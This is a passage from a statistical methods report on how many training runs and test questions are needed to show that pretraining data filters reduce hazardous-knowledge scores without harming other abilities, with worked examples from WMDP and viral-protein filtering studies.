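The runs should differ in everything that could vary if another team repeated the experiment. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) found that most deep-learning evaluations looked only at the effect of the starting weights, and that this effect was a small part of the total variance. It recommends randomising as many sources of variation as possible. In a filter comparison, these include the random draw of refill documents.

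### The correction for few runs

The formula treats σ as known, but most developers have to estimate it from the same runs they are comparing. The multiplier then has to be larger than 1.96, as it was for the earlier five-run interval. The t-distribution gives the multiplier for each number of *degrees of freedom*, here the total number of runs minus the number of variants. With three runs on each of two variants, there are four degrees of freedom and the multiplier is 2.78.

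Calculating power exactly requires the noncentral t-distribution, which describes the test statistic when there is a real difference. For differences of one, two and three standard deviations, the simple rule gives 16, 4 and 2 runs per variant, while the exact calculation gives 17, 6 and 4. The table shows the exact number of runs per variant for 80% power.

| Seed variance | 1-point difference | 2-point difference | 3-point difference |
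|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| 1 point | 17 | 6 | 4 |
| 2 points | 64 | 17 | 9 |

Assuming a seed variance of 1 point, as suggested earlier for WMDP's biology questions, detecting a 1-point difference between two filters takes 34 runs in total. For models the size of O'Brien and colleagues', those runs would cost about $1.6 million at $2.95 per H100-hour. Detecting a 3-point difference takes eight runs, or about $370,000.

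These figures assume that both variants have the same seed variance and that scores follow a bell curve. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, recommend Welch's t-test, which allows the variances to differ. They also examined 42 runs of one reinforcement-learning algorithm whose scores seemed to cluster around two values instead of following a bell curve. They repeatedly drew two groups from these runs and tested whether the groups differed. With five runs per group, Welch's test gave false positives slightly more than 5% of the time, and a bootstrap test about 10%.

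Failed pretraining runs could cause a similar problem. Two of the fifty *PolyPythias* runs were outliers. At that rate, an experiment with twelve runs has a 39% chance of including at least one. A failed run that scores 5 points too low reduces the mean of a group of six by 0.8 points. Developers should decide before training how they will identify and replace failed runs, since a decision made after seeing the hazard scores could favour one filter.

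Simulation can account for complications a formula leaves out. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, recommend generating thousands of artificial results under an assumed true difference, applying the planned test to each, and counting how often it detects the difference. A filter developer could include a 4% failure rate in the simulation to see how much it reduces power. The assumed difference should not simply be the one the experiment has just measured, because a lucky result would then make the experiment look more powerful than it was.

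### What common designs can detect

We can also use the same calculation to find the smallest detectable difference for a fixed number of runs. The next table gives this difference in multiples of the seed variance, for 80% power.

| Runs per variant | Seed variance known from elsewhere | Seed variance estimated from the same runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | Cannot be estimated |
| 2 | 2.8 | 5.7 |
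| 3 | 2.3 | 3.1 |
| 5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

With one run per variant, the developer needs a reliable estimate of seed variance from another experiment, and even then can expect to detect only differences of about four standard deviations or more. For a hazard score with a standard deviation of 1 point across seeds, that is 4 points. With three runs per variant, the developer can expect to detect differences of about 3 points without an outside estimate of the variance.

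Knowing the seed variance from outside the experiment halves the smallest detectable difference when there are two runs per variant, but barely changes it when there are ten.

Two filters may differ even when a test finds no significant difference between them. Showing that they are practically equal requires an equivalence test, which needs its own run-count calculation, as in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026).

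A statistically significant difference can also be false. Colas and colleagues compared two sets of five runs of the same algorithm, with different seeds, and got a p-value of 0.031. At a significance threshold of 0.05, an error like this should happen in one out of twenty comparisons where there is no real difference, even if researchers follow the procedure carefully.

### How well a few runs measure the seed variance

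A few runs give a very rough estimate of the seed variance. The table shows the 95% interval for the true value as a multiple of the estimate, assuming scores follow a bell curve.

| Runs used for the estimate | Degrees of freedom | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2 runs of one variant | 1 | 0.45 to 32 times |
| 3 runs of one variant | 2 | 0.5 to 6.3 times |
| 5 runs of one variant | 4 | 0.6 to 2.9 times |
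| 10 runs of one variant | 9 | 0.7 to 1.8 times |
| 20 runs of one variant | 19 | 0.8 to 1.5 times |
| 3 runs of each of six variants | 12 | 0.7 to 1.7 times |

If three runs have a standard deviation of 1 point, the true standard deviation across seeds could plausibly be anything from 0.5 to 6.3 points. An estimate from three runs is also too low 63% of the time, which leads developers to plan experiments that are too small.

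Suppose the true standard deviation across seeds is 1 point, but a pilot of three runs gives an estimate of 0.6. A pilot this small gives an estimate that low or lower about 30% of the time. A developer who wants to detect a 2-point difference would conclude that three runs per variant are enough, but the experiment would have only 46% power. Colas and colleagues give a similar example in which a low estimate from five runs reduces the planned number of runs from 17 to 7.

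They recommend at least 20 runs for the pilot study. That is practical for small models, but 20 runs with models the size of O'Brien and colleagues' would cost over $900,000. *ReasonBENCH* (2025) could use 30 runs per configuration because it repeated tests of language models without training any.

*Pooling* the seed variance estimates from all filter variants lowers the smallest detectable difference without additional training. This assumes that all variants have the same seed variance, so every variant with at least two runs helps estimate it. When each has the same number of runs, the developer averages the squared standard deviations and takes the square root. Six variants with three runs each provide twelve degrees of freedom, which lowers the smallest detectable difference between any two of them from 3.1 to about 2.5 standard deviations.

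Sengupta (2026), in *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, pooled seed variance across configurations to compare changes to the design of a small language model. The experiment had 16 configurations with two seeds each, plus three extra runs of one configuration. Two runs give almost no information about the seed variance of a single configuration, but all 35 runs together provided 19 degrees of freedom and a pooled estimate of seed variation of 0.0036 in units of loss.

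Before running the second seed, Sengupta had estimated the noise from the differences between configurations, assuming that most of the changes had no effect. This gave a seed variance of about 0.020, nearly six times the later estimate, because many of the changes did have an effect. A developer with one run on each of six filters would have the same problem, because the spread of the six scores includes both the noise and the effects of the filters, which can't be separated without repeated runs or outside information.

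A pooled estimate of seed variance can mislead when some variants are noisier than others. *Who Moved the Frontier?* (2026) tested a change to the batch and a change to the depth in a training recipe, separately and together, with ten seeds for each combination. The standard deviations, in thousandths of a bit per byte (a measure of how well a model predicts text), were 11 for the original recipe, 35 and 45 for the single changes, and 112 for both together. The standard error of the final result was 1.6 times what the researchers would have expected from their earlier pooled estimate, so reaching the expected precision would take about 2.6 times as many runs.

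Removing a few percent of the corpus is a small change, so models trained on the filtered data probably have about the same seed variance as the unfiltered model. This is less likely to hold for a very strict filter, or for one that lowers the hazard score close to chance.

### Comparing many filters

Six filter variants form 6 × 5/2 = 15 pairs. If all six are equally good and the developer tests each pair at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is about 37%. It would be 54% if the fifteen comparisons were independent, but they aren't, because each variant appears in five of them.

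The *Bonferroni correction* divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. With fifteen, each comparison has to pass a 0.33% test, and the required gap rises from 1.96 to 2.94 standard errors. The sample-size rule becomes

n ≈ 29 × (σ/Δ)²,

which is nearly twice as many runs. With a seed variance of 1 point and a true difference of 2 points, five runs per variant would be enough without the correction if the developer pooled all six variants. With the correction, it takes eight. That raises the total from 30 runs to 48, and the cost at O'Brien and colleagues' size from $1.4 million to $2.2 million.

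Sengupta also had fifteen comparisons and used the very similar Šidák correction, which widened each comparison's margin of error from about ±0.0027 to ±0.0043. Five of the ten largest effects were smaller than 0.012, so a noisier experiment would have missed them.

A developer needs fewer runs if they decide in advance which comparisons matter. Testing only whether each of five filters beats no filter takes five comparisons instead of fifteen, and the rule falls to about 23 × (σ/Δ)². A developer who looks at all fifteen and then reports the five most impressive still has to correct for fifteen.

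### Why winning filters look better than they are

Small experiments also exaggerate the differences they detect. In the earlier example, with one run per variant and a standard deviation of 1 point across seeds, a gap had to exceed 2.8 points to be significant. If the true difference is 2 points, the experiment can detect it only when chance pushes the measured gap above 2.8. The table shows the average exaggeration.

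| True difference | Power | Average size of a significant gap | Significant gaps that favour the wrong filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 11% | 3.4 points | 3.5% |
| 2 points | 29% | 3.7 points | 0.1% |
| 3 points | 56% | 4.0 points | Almost none |

A significant gap in this experiment will usually be between 3 and 4 points, whether the true difference is 1 point or 3, so its size is weak evidence of how good the filter is. With five runs per variant and a true difference of 2 points, significant gaps are on average only 7% larger than the true difference.

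Statisticians call the average overstatement the *exaggeration ratio*, or Type M error, and they call the chance that a significant result points the wrong way the Type S error. *Statistical methods for linguistic research* (2016) gives an example with an exaggeration ratio of about 5, in which 6% of significant results point the wrong way. Noise from having too few test questions causes the same problem. Card and colleagues consider two models that differ by 2 points on a 500-question test and agree on 90% of the questions. The test has about 25% power, and significant results exaggerate the difference by a factor of 1.9. With 2,000 questions, power is nearly 80% and the factor falls to 1.1.

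Choosing the best of several filters exaggerates its estimated effect, even if nobody runs a significance test. Suppose a developer tries six filters whose true effects lower the hazard score by 2 points on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The developer trains one model per filter, with a standard deviation between seeds of 1 point, and picks the filter with the lowest hazard score.

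The scores vary because of both noise and real differences, so their standard deviation is √(1² + 0.5²), or 1.12 points. The best of six draws from a bell curve is on average 1.27 standard deviations better than the mean. The winning filter will therefore seem to lower the score by

2 + 1.27 × 1.12 ≈ 3.4 points.

Real differences account for only 0.25 of the total variance of 1.25, or 20%. On average, only 20% of the winner's lead over the other filters is real, and its true effect is about 2.3 points. A developer who relied on the measured effect would overstate the filter's benefit by half.

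With five runs per filter, the winning filter would seem to lower the score by 2.85 points, while its true effect would average 2.47 points. Repeated runs therefore reduce the exaggeration and lead to a better choice of filter. Noise in the unfiltered model's score makes the measured effect less certain but does not exaggerate it on average, provided the developer does not also choose among unfiltered runs.

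Retraining the winning filter with new seeds and reporting only the new scores removes the part of the exaggeration that comes from lucky training runs, though the winner may still be unusually well suited to the questions in the test. This requires extra runs for one filter instead of six.

### Two corpus comparisons with repeated runs

The five-seed experiment in *ReScraper* is a good example of a comparison with enough runs. The 400-million-parameter models trained on text cleaned by the new ReScraper method averaged 1.23 points more on Core than those trained on the output of an existing method called UltraX. The pooled standard deviation is 0.37, so the standard error of the difference is

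0.37 × √(2/5) ≈ 0.24 points,

and with eight degrees of freedom the 95% interval is 1.23 ± 0.54, or 0.7 to 1.8 points. The difference is 3.3 times the seed variance, so a team planning to detect a gap of that size would need only three runs per corpus.

The experiment also helps judge the paper's other results, which compare single runs. If every corpus has the same seed variance, two single runs must differ by about 1.03 points for the difference to be significant. ReScraper's 1.40-point lead over UltraX exceeds this threshold, but a set of simple rules from the FineWeb corpus came closer at this size, scoring 14.65 in a single run, 0.69 points behind ReScraper. Confirming a lead of that size would take about six runs per corpus. The next method, DataOrchestra, was 0.05 points from FineWeb's rules, a gap that would take about 900 runs per corpus to confirm.

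The main result for the 1.4-billion-parameter model also has a selection problem. The team trained a model of this size on the output of each of several versions of ReScraper. The best version scored 27.35 points, and the others scored between 25.42 and 26.60. The paper uses that best score as its main result at this size, so the result is probably somewhat too high. The five runs at 400 million parameters are better evidence because they weren't used to choose the best version.

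*The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* describes a larger experiment with fewer seeds. It compared random selection of training documents, an existing selection method called DSIR, and a new filter that keeps documents whose vocabulary resembles that of the target tests. The team applied each method to two web corpora and trained models of 1.34 and 3.33 billion parameters on the selected documents. They used three seeds for each of the twelve combinations, for a total of 36 runs.

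The new filter had the highest average score on the seven target tests for both corpora, both model sizes and every seed. Its lead over the other methods ranged from 1.7 to 3.6 points, and Welch's test gave a p-value below 0.005 for every comparison.

The standard deviations in the twelve groups ranged from 0.03 to 0.56 points. Estimates from three runs vary widely, so this range does not show that some methods are almost twenty times as noisy as others. Pooling within each model size gives a standard deviation of about 0.38 points for the smaller models and 0.20 for the larger ones. The new filter's leads are between 4.5 and 17 times the pooled standard deviation, well above the 3.1 times that is the smallest lead three runs per variant can detect.

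Three seeds were too few for some of the paper's comparisons. On one corpus, the smaller models averaged 62.96% with another selection method, BETR, and 62.49% with the new filter. That gap is about 1.2 times the pooled seed variance, and detecting it would take around twelve runs per method.

The team also checked whether the choice of documents adds noise. For six combinations of corpus, model size and method, they kept the training seed fixed and drew three different sets of documents. The pooled standard deviation was 0.38 points, compared with 0.32 when they fixed the documents and varied the seed. This supports the earlier suggestion that a new draw of refill documents produces about as much variation as a new seed.

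A hazard test would probably need more runs than this experiment did. The filter here was designed to raise scores on the target tests, so its effect was large, and averaging seven tests reduced the noise. On the average of four other tests, the standard deviation for one group reached 1.37 points.

### Whether one larger model would be a better use of the compute

Repeated runs use compute that could train a larger model. A larger model can be more useful because developers usually want to know how a filter will affect a model much bigger than the ones in the experiment, and the effect can change with size, as it did in Maiwald and colleagues' protein models.

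Magnusson and colleagues ranked 25 data recipes using models of a single small size, such as 150 million parameters, and compared this ranking with one based on three-seed averages at 1 billion parameters. About 80% of recipe pairs were in the same order in both. Using more compute for the small experiments steadily improved the agreement. Some of the disagreements probably came from noise, which repeated runs would reduce, but others may have come from recipes whose order really changes as models grow.

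A single larger run still contains seed noise, however, and provides no way to measure it. *ReScraper* reports that each run takes 26 GPU-hours at 400 million parameters, 240 at 1.4 billion and 740 at 2.8 billion. With the compute for one 1.4-billion-parameter run per corpus, a team could train nine 400-million-parameter models per corpus. The team could then detect a difference of 1.4 times the seed noise, compared with 4 times for the single larger run. The larger model is therefore more likely to reveal a difference only if the filter's effect, relative to the noise, is nearly three times as large at that size.

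The better design also depends on what the developer will do with the result. A developer choosing between two equally expensive filters can pick the one with the better score. With one run each and a standard deviation of 1 point across seeds, this picks the better filter 76% of the time when the true difference is 1 point, and 92% of the time when it is 2. Most wrong choices happen when the filters are nearly equal, so they do little harm. For this purpose, one larger run per filter can be a sensible use of compute.

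A developer needs repeated runs at one model size or more before stating publicly that a filter removes hazardous knowledge, or how much. A reasonable compromise is to repeat the comparison on smaller models, then train one filtered and one unfiltered model at the largest affordable size. If the small models show a 4-point reduction and the large pair shows none, the effect may not carry over to the larger size, and the developer can decide whether to pay for more large runs.

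## Showing that a difference is absent

The run counts above are for finding a difference, but filter developers also want to report that the hazard score is no different from chance and that the model's other abilities are unharmed. O'Brien and colleagues describe their filtered models as having "unaffected general capabilities", and Chen and colleagues write that their filter worked "while preserving its beneficial capabilities".

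### Why a non-significant difference is weak evidence

Suppose a filter lowers a retained-ability score by 2 points and the standard deviation across seeds is 1 point. According to the earlier power figures, a developer with one run per variant would miss the damage 71% of the time and could truthfully report no significant harm. With five runs per variant, the developer would miss it only 21% of the time, so training fewer models makes a report of no significant harm more likely.

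This also happens with hazard scores. On a 100-question test, any score up to 33% is statistically indistinguishable from guessing, although a model that scores 33% probably answers about a tenth of the questions without guessing. On a 4,000-question test, the limit falls to 26.3%.

This mistake is common in other fields. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) found 108 articles in one psychology journal that contained the words "no effect", and almost all of them relied on a non-significant result. An experiment can't show that a difference is exactly zero, but it can show that the difference is too small to matter, provided someone has decided how small that is.

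### The equivalence test step by step

An equivalence test assumes that the difference between two filters is large enough to matter, and the developer needs evidence to reject that assumption. Having too few training runs or evaluation questions therefore makes it harder to show that the difference is too small to matter.

The developer first chooses a margin, the smallest difference that would matter, such as 1 point on a retained-ability test. Suppose the developer then trains five models per variant, and the filtered models average 0.3 points lower than the unfiltered ones, with a pooled standard deviation of 0.5 points. The standard error of the difference is 0.5 × √(2/5), or 0.32 points.

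The next step is to run two one-sided tests. The first tests whether the filter could lower the score by 1 point or more. The measured difference of −0.3 is 0.7 points above that limit, or 2.2 standard errors, which gives a p-value of about 0.03. The second tests whether the filter could raise the score by 1 point or more. The measured difference is 1.3 points below that limit, or 4.1 standard errors, so this p-value is much smaller. Both p-values are below 0.05, so the two variants are equivalent within 1 point.

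A more direct way to reach the same result is to check the 90% confidence interval. With eight degrees of freedom, it extends 1.86 standard errors on each side of the estimate, from −0.9 to +0.3 points. The variants count as equivalent if the whole interval lies inside ±1 point, as it does here. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each one-sided test allows a 5% error at one end. The overall false-positive rate is still at most 5%, since the true difference can't be beyond both limits at once.

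Two variants can differ significantly and still be equivalent within a chosen margin. *NOLLI* (2026), a puzzle benchmark in English and Korean, tested whether 12 models did equally well in both languages. The margin was 10 points, the tolerance already used to sort puzzles by difficulty. All 12 models passed, although a paired test found significant differences of up to 4.8 points in four of them.

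A comparison can also fail to show either a difference or equivalence. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* compares two ways of training an image model, with two runs each. The average scores differed by 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1, less than the equivalence margin of 0.01, but the test could not establish equivalence. In simulations with the same amount of noise, tests with two runs per method established equivalence only about 3% of the time, even when the methods were identical. A failed equivalence test therefore doesn't prove that the methods differ.

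### The one-sided version

A developer who wants to show that a filter does no harm doesn't need to rule out an improvement, so only the first of the two tests is necessary. Statisticians call this a *non-inferiority test*, and drug companies use it when giving patients a placebo would be unethical. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance, *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016), describes the aim as showing that a new drug is "not materially worse" than an existing one.

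In the example above, the lower end of the 90% interval is −0.9 points, so the filtered models are no more than 1 point worse. The FDA normally uses a 95% interval, which allows a 2.5% error rate at the lower end. For the same data, that interval extends to −1.03 points, so the filtered models would narrowly fail the test for a 1-point margin. A developer should choose both the margin and the error rate in advance.

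Some pretraining studies already report one-sided limits. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) tested a constraint on a model's weights with three seeds per setting. One setting helped with some seeds and hurt with others. The intervals still ruled out an improvement in loss of more than 0.0049 with the shortest training and 0.0003 with the longest.

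The FDA also warns that two drugs can look alike because neither worked. Similarly, filtered and unfiltered models can score alike on a test of retained ability because it is too hard for both. Madaan and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter models scored barely above chance on lettered MMLU, so a filter that removed much of their academic knowledge could hardly have lowered that score. Such a test can support a claim of no harm only if the unfiltered model scores well above chance.

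A deliberately damaging filter, such as one that removes all biology, would show whether the test can detect harm. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) includes a control of this kind. It compares rules for choosing which few of a language model's many subnetworks process each token. Several rules gave nearly the same loss, but another lowered it by 0.033, with a 90% interval of 0.025 to 0.041, so the experiment could detect a difference of that size.

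### Who should set the margin

The choice of margin can decide whether two models count as equivalent. In *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts*, five of ten pairs of models were equivalent within 0.02 units of loss, and all ten within 0.03. Researchers who choose the margin after seeing the data can usually find one that gives the answer they want.

*Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* recommends setting the margin at the smallest difference that would change a practical decision. For abilities the model should retain, the people who will deploy it are well placed to say how large a loss would make them reject the filter. The FDA's method, a useful starting point, caps the margin at the existing drug's entire benefit over a placebo, then uses clinical judgment to determine how much of that benefit the new drug must keep. Similarly, an unfiltered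 model that scores 45% on a four-option biology test is 20 points above chance, so a 2-point margin would preserve 90% of that gain.

The hazard margin is harder to set because no established scale converts WMDP points into help for an attacker. Biosecurity specialists and whoever is responsible for releasing the model should choose it, since a developer who wants to advertise the filter would benefit from a wide margin. One option is to convert the margin into the number of questions a model could answer without guessing. A score 2 points above chance corresponds to 2.7% of the questions, or about 23 out of 868. A specialist could look at sets of 23 questions and judge whether knowing the answers would matter.

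Lakens suggests that researchers with no practical grounds for choosing a margin use the smallest one they have the resources to test with adequate power. For filters, this would bring back the original problem, because a team with fewer runs could describe more damage as negligible. If scores vary across seeds with a standard deviation of 1 point, a team with 18 runs per variant would get a margin of 1 point, and a team with five would get about 2. A developer who can't justify a margin should publish the 90% interval and let readers apply their own.

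### Showing that a hazard score is at chance

Suppose a filter works perfectly, and the model guesses on all 868 questions in the reduced WMDP biology test. Its true score is 25%, with a standard error of 1.47 points. The 90% interval extends

1.645 × 1.47 ≈ 2.4 points

on either side of the measured score. Even if the model scored exactly 25%, the interval would run from 22.6 to 27.4%, so the developer could not show that the score is within 2 points of chance.

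For 80% power, the measured score has to land close enough to 25% four times out of five, which leaves a 10% chance of missing on each side. This adds 1.28 standard errors to the 1.645, and the number of questions is

0.25 × 0.75 × (1.645 + 1.28)²/0.02² ≈ 4,000.

The WMDP benchmark has only 3,668 questions, and most of them are not about biology. The table shows what tests of different lengths can establish about a model that only guesses. It accounts only for question-sampling error.

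| Questions | 90% interval | Margin with 80% power, two-sided | Margin with 80% power, one-sided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 408 (WMDP chemistry) | ±3.5 points | 6.3 points | 5.3 points |
| 868 (reduced WMDP biology) | ±2.4 points | 4.3 points | 3.7 points |
| 1,273 (full WMDP biology) | ±2.0 points | 3.6 points | 3.0 points |
| 3,668 (all of WMDP) | ±1.2 points | 2.1 points | 1.8 points |

The one-sided column applies to the claim that the score is *no more than* a given margin above chance, which is usually what a developer wants to know. With a 2-point margin, 80% power requires about 2,900 questions. With 868 questions, the power is 39%.

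The model trained with O'Brien and colleagues' strictest filter scored 24.4% on the cloze questions, with a 90% interval of 22.2 to 26.6%. This result passes the one-sided test for scoring no more than 2 points above 25%, but the interval is too wide to show that the score is within 2 points of 25% in both directions.

### Adding the variation between runs

Those calculations concern one finished model. A claim about the filter also has to allow for seed variance. For two variants with a seed variance of σ and a margin of δ, the number of runs per variant for 80% power is

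n = 2 × (1.645 + 1.28)² × (σ/δ)² ≈ 17 × (σ/δ)².

This rule is almost the same as the one for detecting a difference, which had 16 in place of 17. Ruling out a 1-point difference therefore takes about as many runs as detecting one. The next table includes the correction for estimating the seed variance from the same runs. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* advises never using fewer than five runs, because the formula is unreliable below that, so the table uses five as its minimum.

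| Seed variance | 1-point margin | 2-point margin | 3-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 point | 18 | 6 | 5 |
| 2 points | 70 | 18 | 9 |

If scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation (σ) of 1 point, showing that a filter changes a score by less than 1 point (δ) takes 36 training runs in total. These would cost about $1.7 million for models the size of those in O'Brien et al. Ruling out a change of δ or more in only one direction, such as a drop, takes about 12 × (σ/δ)² runs per variant instead of 17 × (σ/δ)².

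These counts assume that the filter has no effect. Showing that a slightly harmful filter stays within the margin takes many more runs. If the true difference is half the margin, the multiplier rises from 17 to about 49. In the image-model example, the comparison would have needed 12 runs per method if the methods were identical, but 42 if the true difference was as large as the measured one.

Using a small pilot to choose the number of runs also reduces power. The same paper simulated the whole procedure using 1,000 small image classifiers that differed only in their seeds. When a pilot of five runs per method set the size of the main experiment, equivalence tests with a target power of 80% succeeded only 60 to 66% of the time. Using a cautious upper estimate of the pilot's variance raised this to 78 to 80%, but required about one and a half times as many runs.

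Extra runs can't replace extra questions in supporting the at-chance claim. If the answers of different runs have a correlation of 0.5, half of the question-sampling variance is shared by all runs and does not average out. On 868 questions, five runs would narrow the 90% interval only from ±2.4 to about ±1.9 points, and no number of runs would narrow it below ±1.7.

### Filtering viral proteins from protein models

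In October 2026, Maiwald and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford, SecureBio and other organisations published one of the few filter studies with a formal equivalence test. They used the design of ESM-2, a family of models that learn from protein sequences by predicting hidden amino acids, the units that make up a protein.

The full training set had about 49.5 million sequences. The team built four filters, each removing everything the narrower ones did and more:

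| Filter | What it removes | Share of sequences removed |
|---|---|---|
| Tier 3 | Proteins from human-infecting viruses | 0.11% |
| Tier 2 | Proteins from viruses that infect eukaryotes (animals, plants, fungi and similar organisms) | 0.26% |
| Tier 1 | Proteins from all viruses | 0.88% |
| Tier 0 | All viral proteins and similar non-viral ones | 4.77% |

The 23 models, all trained from scratch, had 8 million, 35 million, 150 million, 650 million or 3 billion parameters. Each of the four smaller sizes had an unfiltered model and one for every filter, while the largest had only the unfiltered, tier-1 and tier-0 versions. Every model trained for 150,000 steps on about 315 billion tokens.

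AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) describes filtering as effective and selective, but not necessarily durable. Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins, and the effect grew with model size. At 3 billion parameters, one family, the retroviruses, accounted for about 78% of the performance loss from the tier-1 filter. Further training on the removed sequences restored the lost performance for less than $80 of compute.

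The study's p-values are extremely small because the team calculated paired standard errors across 5,161 viral sequences. At 8 million parameters, the average difference was 0.006 nats (the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural) with a p-value of 4 × 10⁻³⁵, which implies a standard error of about 0.0005 nats. The same two models would almost certainly differ on other viral sequences too.

Maiwald and colleagues trained only one seed per model, which they name as a limitation, so their p-values do not show whether two newly trained models would differ in the same way. For one set of tests, they state that the results measure variation across proteins, "not across independently trained model runs". Such a test can mislead. In *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts*, a paired test found a significant gap of 0.013 in loss between two models that had the same recipe and different seeds.

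The spread between seeds for these protein models is unknown. Kim and colleagues measured a standard deviation of 0.008 nats between seeds on a small text model, so the difference between two such runs would have a standard deviation of about 0.012 nats. The table uses 0.012 as a rough reference for the size of the tier-1 filter's effect.

| Parameters | Increase in viral loss (nats) | p-value across sequences | Multiple of the text-model yardstick |
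|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 0.006 | 4 × 10⁻³⁵ | 0.5 |
| 35 million | 0.019 | Below 10⁻⁹⁹ | 1.6 |
| 150 million | 0.074 | 4 × 10⁻⁸¹ | 6 |
| 650 million | 0.125 | Below 10⁻⁹⁹ | 11 |
| 3 billion | 0.173 | Below 10⁻⁹⁹ | 15 |

Seed noise probably doesn't explain the three largest effects, especially since they came from separate runs and grew steadily with model size. The effect at 8 million parameters could easily be noise, despite its p-value.

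The comparison of the broadest filter (tier 0) with the narrowest (tier 3) needs the same caution. Tier-0 models predicted viral proteins worse than tier-3 models at every size that had both, with p-values below 2 × 10⁻⁶. At 650 million parameters, the tier-0 filter removed 42 times as many sequences as the tier-3 filter and had 1.6 times the effect (0.161 nats compared with 0.102). The difference of 0.059 nats is about five times the yardstick, so it is probably real. But on influenza proteins, the same two models differed by only 0.007 nats. The p-value was 0.003, but two seeds of one recipe could plausibly differ by as much.

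The team tested the claim of no harm on 3,000 non-viral sequences. The tier-1 filter changed the loss by no more than 0.008 nats at any size, and the results were equivalent within ±0.02 nats, with p-values below 3 × 10⁻¹². These p-values again account only for the choice of sequences. If non-viral loss varied between seeds as much as the text model's did, the 90% interval for one pair of runs would extend 0.019 nats either way, and a measured gap of 0.008 nats would not pass the ±0.02 test.

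The results across sizes provide better evidence. Each size had its own pair of runs, so the five gaps reflect seed noise as well as the filter. If we treat them as five independent repeats, the 90% interval for the average gap must lie within about ±0.012 nats, since no single gap exceeded 0.008. This is inside the margin, so the claim that filtering spares non-viral proteins holds on average across the five sizes. The margin is generous for the small models, though, because the filter's effect on *viral* proteins was also smaller than 0.02 nats at 8 million and 35 million parameters and would count as absent by the same standard.

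Another test in the study suggests that seed noise can be substantial. It measured how well the models' internal calculations reveal which parts of a folded protein touch. At 650 million parameters, the four filters changed the score on non-viral proteins by between −0.57 and +0.73 points. The largest gain had a p-value below 10⁻⁷, but there is no obvious reason why removing viral proteins should help with one filter and hurt with another. If the scatter is all noise, the standard deviation between runs is roughly 0.6 points.

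Measuring the noise directly would not cost much at the smaller sizes. Under the team's assumptions about hardware efficiency and price, one 150-million-parameter run costs a little under $1,000. Four more seeds each for the unfiltered and tier-1 models would cost about $7,500 and provide the five runs per variant that an equivalence test needs.

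## Getting more precision from the same compute

Most teams can't afford to train a language model many times, but they can get more information from each run. The techniques below remove different kinds of noise, though few of them greatly reduce the variation between training seeds.

### Sharing seeds between filter variants

A developer who trains every filter variant with the same set of seeds can compare the variants seed by seed. If single runs have a variance of σ², and two runs with the same seed have a correlation of ρ, then

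variance of the difference = 2σ²(1 − ρ).

Sharing seeds across filters takes no extra compute. It would halve the number of runs a comparison needs if the paired scores had a correlation of 0.5, but would save no runs if they were uncorrelated.

However, a filter changes the order of the data, so variants with the same seed share only their starting weights. These weights account for about 23% of the variance between runs, according to the earlier estimate from Kim and colleagues' loss measurements. If a given set of weights shifts the results by the same amount under both filters, the correlation between the two variants' results is about 0.23.

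An experiment on image generators suggests a similar value. *The FID Lottery* (2026) combined ten sets of starting weights with 15 choices of data order and training noise, and scored the generators by FID, which measures how much generated images differ from real ones. Averaged over the 15 choices, the sets of weights differed by at most 0.78 points, compared with 1.66 points between ordinary runs. If there were 25 ordinary runs, as the paper's description implies, the starting weights account for roughly a third of the variance. Weights that did well with one data order therefore had only a small advantage with another.

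*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* compares three pairs of language models. Both models in a pair read the same text in the same order, but they started from different weights because only one had first trained on artificial sequences. A filter experiment can do the reverse, changing the text while keeping the starting weights the same. The models trained on artificial sequences gained 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points over the other model in each pair, with a standard deviation of 0.12. Judging by the spread of the models without that training, independent runs would have given a standard deviation of about 0.36.

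Those scores imply a correlation of about 0.9. But with only three pairs, unrelated runs would produce a correlation that high 13% of the time. Correlations on the ten individual tests average only 0.27 and range from −0.24 to almost 1. A hazard score also comes from a single test, so 0.2 to 0.4 is a more realistic guess for a filter comparison.

Pairing also leaves fewer degrees of freedom. With five runs per variant, a seed-by-seed analysis has four instead of eight, which raises the multiplier for a 95% interval from 2.31 to 2.78. Pairing therefore narrows the interval only if the correlation between paired runs is above 0.31, or above 0.58 with three runs per variant.

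Pairing runs by seed reduces the degrees of freedom, but comparing several variants together removes most of this disadvantage. With six variants and three shared seeds, a developer can estimate one average effect for each seed from all 18 scores. This leaves ten degrees of freedom instead of twelve, so pairing helps if the correlation between scores that share a seed is above 0.04. It makes sense to share seeds anyway, but to plan the number of runs as if the correlation were zero.

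### Branching from a shared checkpoint

Developers can also train one model most of the way, save a checkpoint, and finish the training several times from there. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) used this method to estimate the noise in its experiments. The researchers trained a 1.6-billion-parameter model through 90% of a 160-billion-token run, then completed the last 10% three times, each time on a different set of text.

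A full run took 1,536 H100-hours, so the three branches would have taken about 1,840 hours in total, compared with 4,600 for three separate runs. The finished models averaged 55.7, 55.5 and 55.6% across ten tests, a standard deviation of 0.1 points. The standard deviation on individual tests was as high as 0.9 points.

These figures understate the full seed variance. All three models started from the same weights and trained on the same first 144 billion tokens, so any random variation up to that point affected them equally. They also had little opportunity to diverge after they split, because the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the weights, had already fallen to about an eighth of its peak.

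If b branches come from one partly trained model (the trunk), the variance of their average score is

V(trunk) + V(branch)/b.

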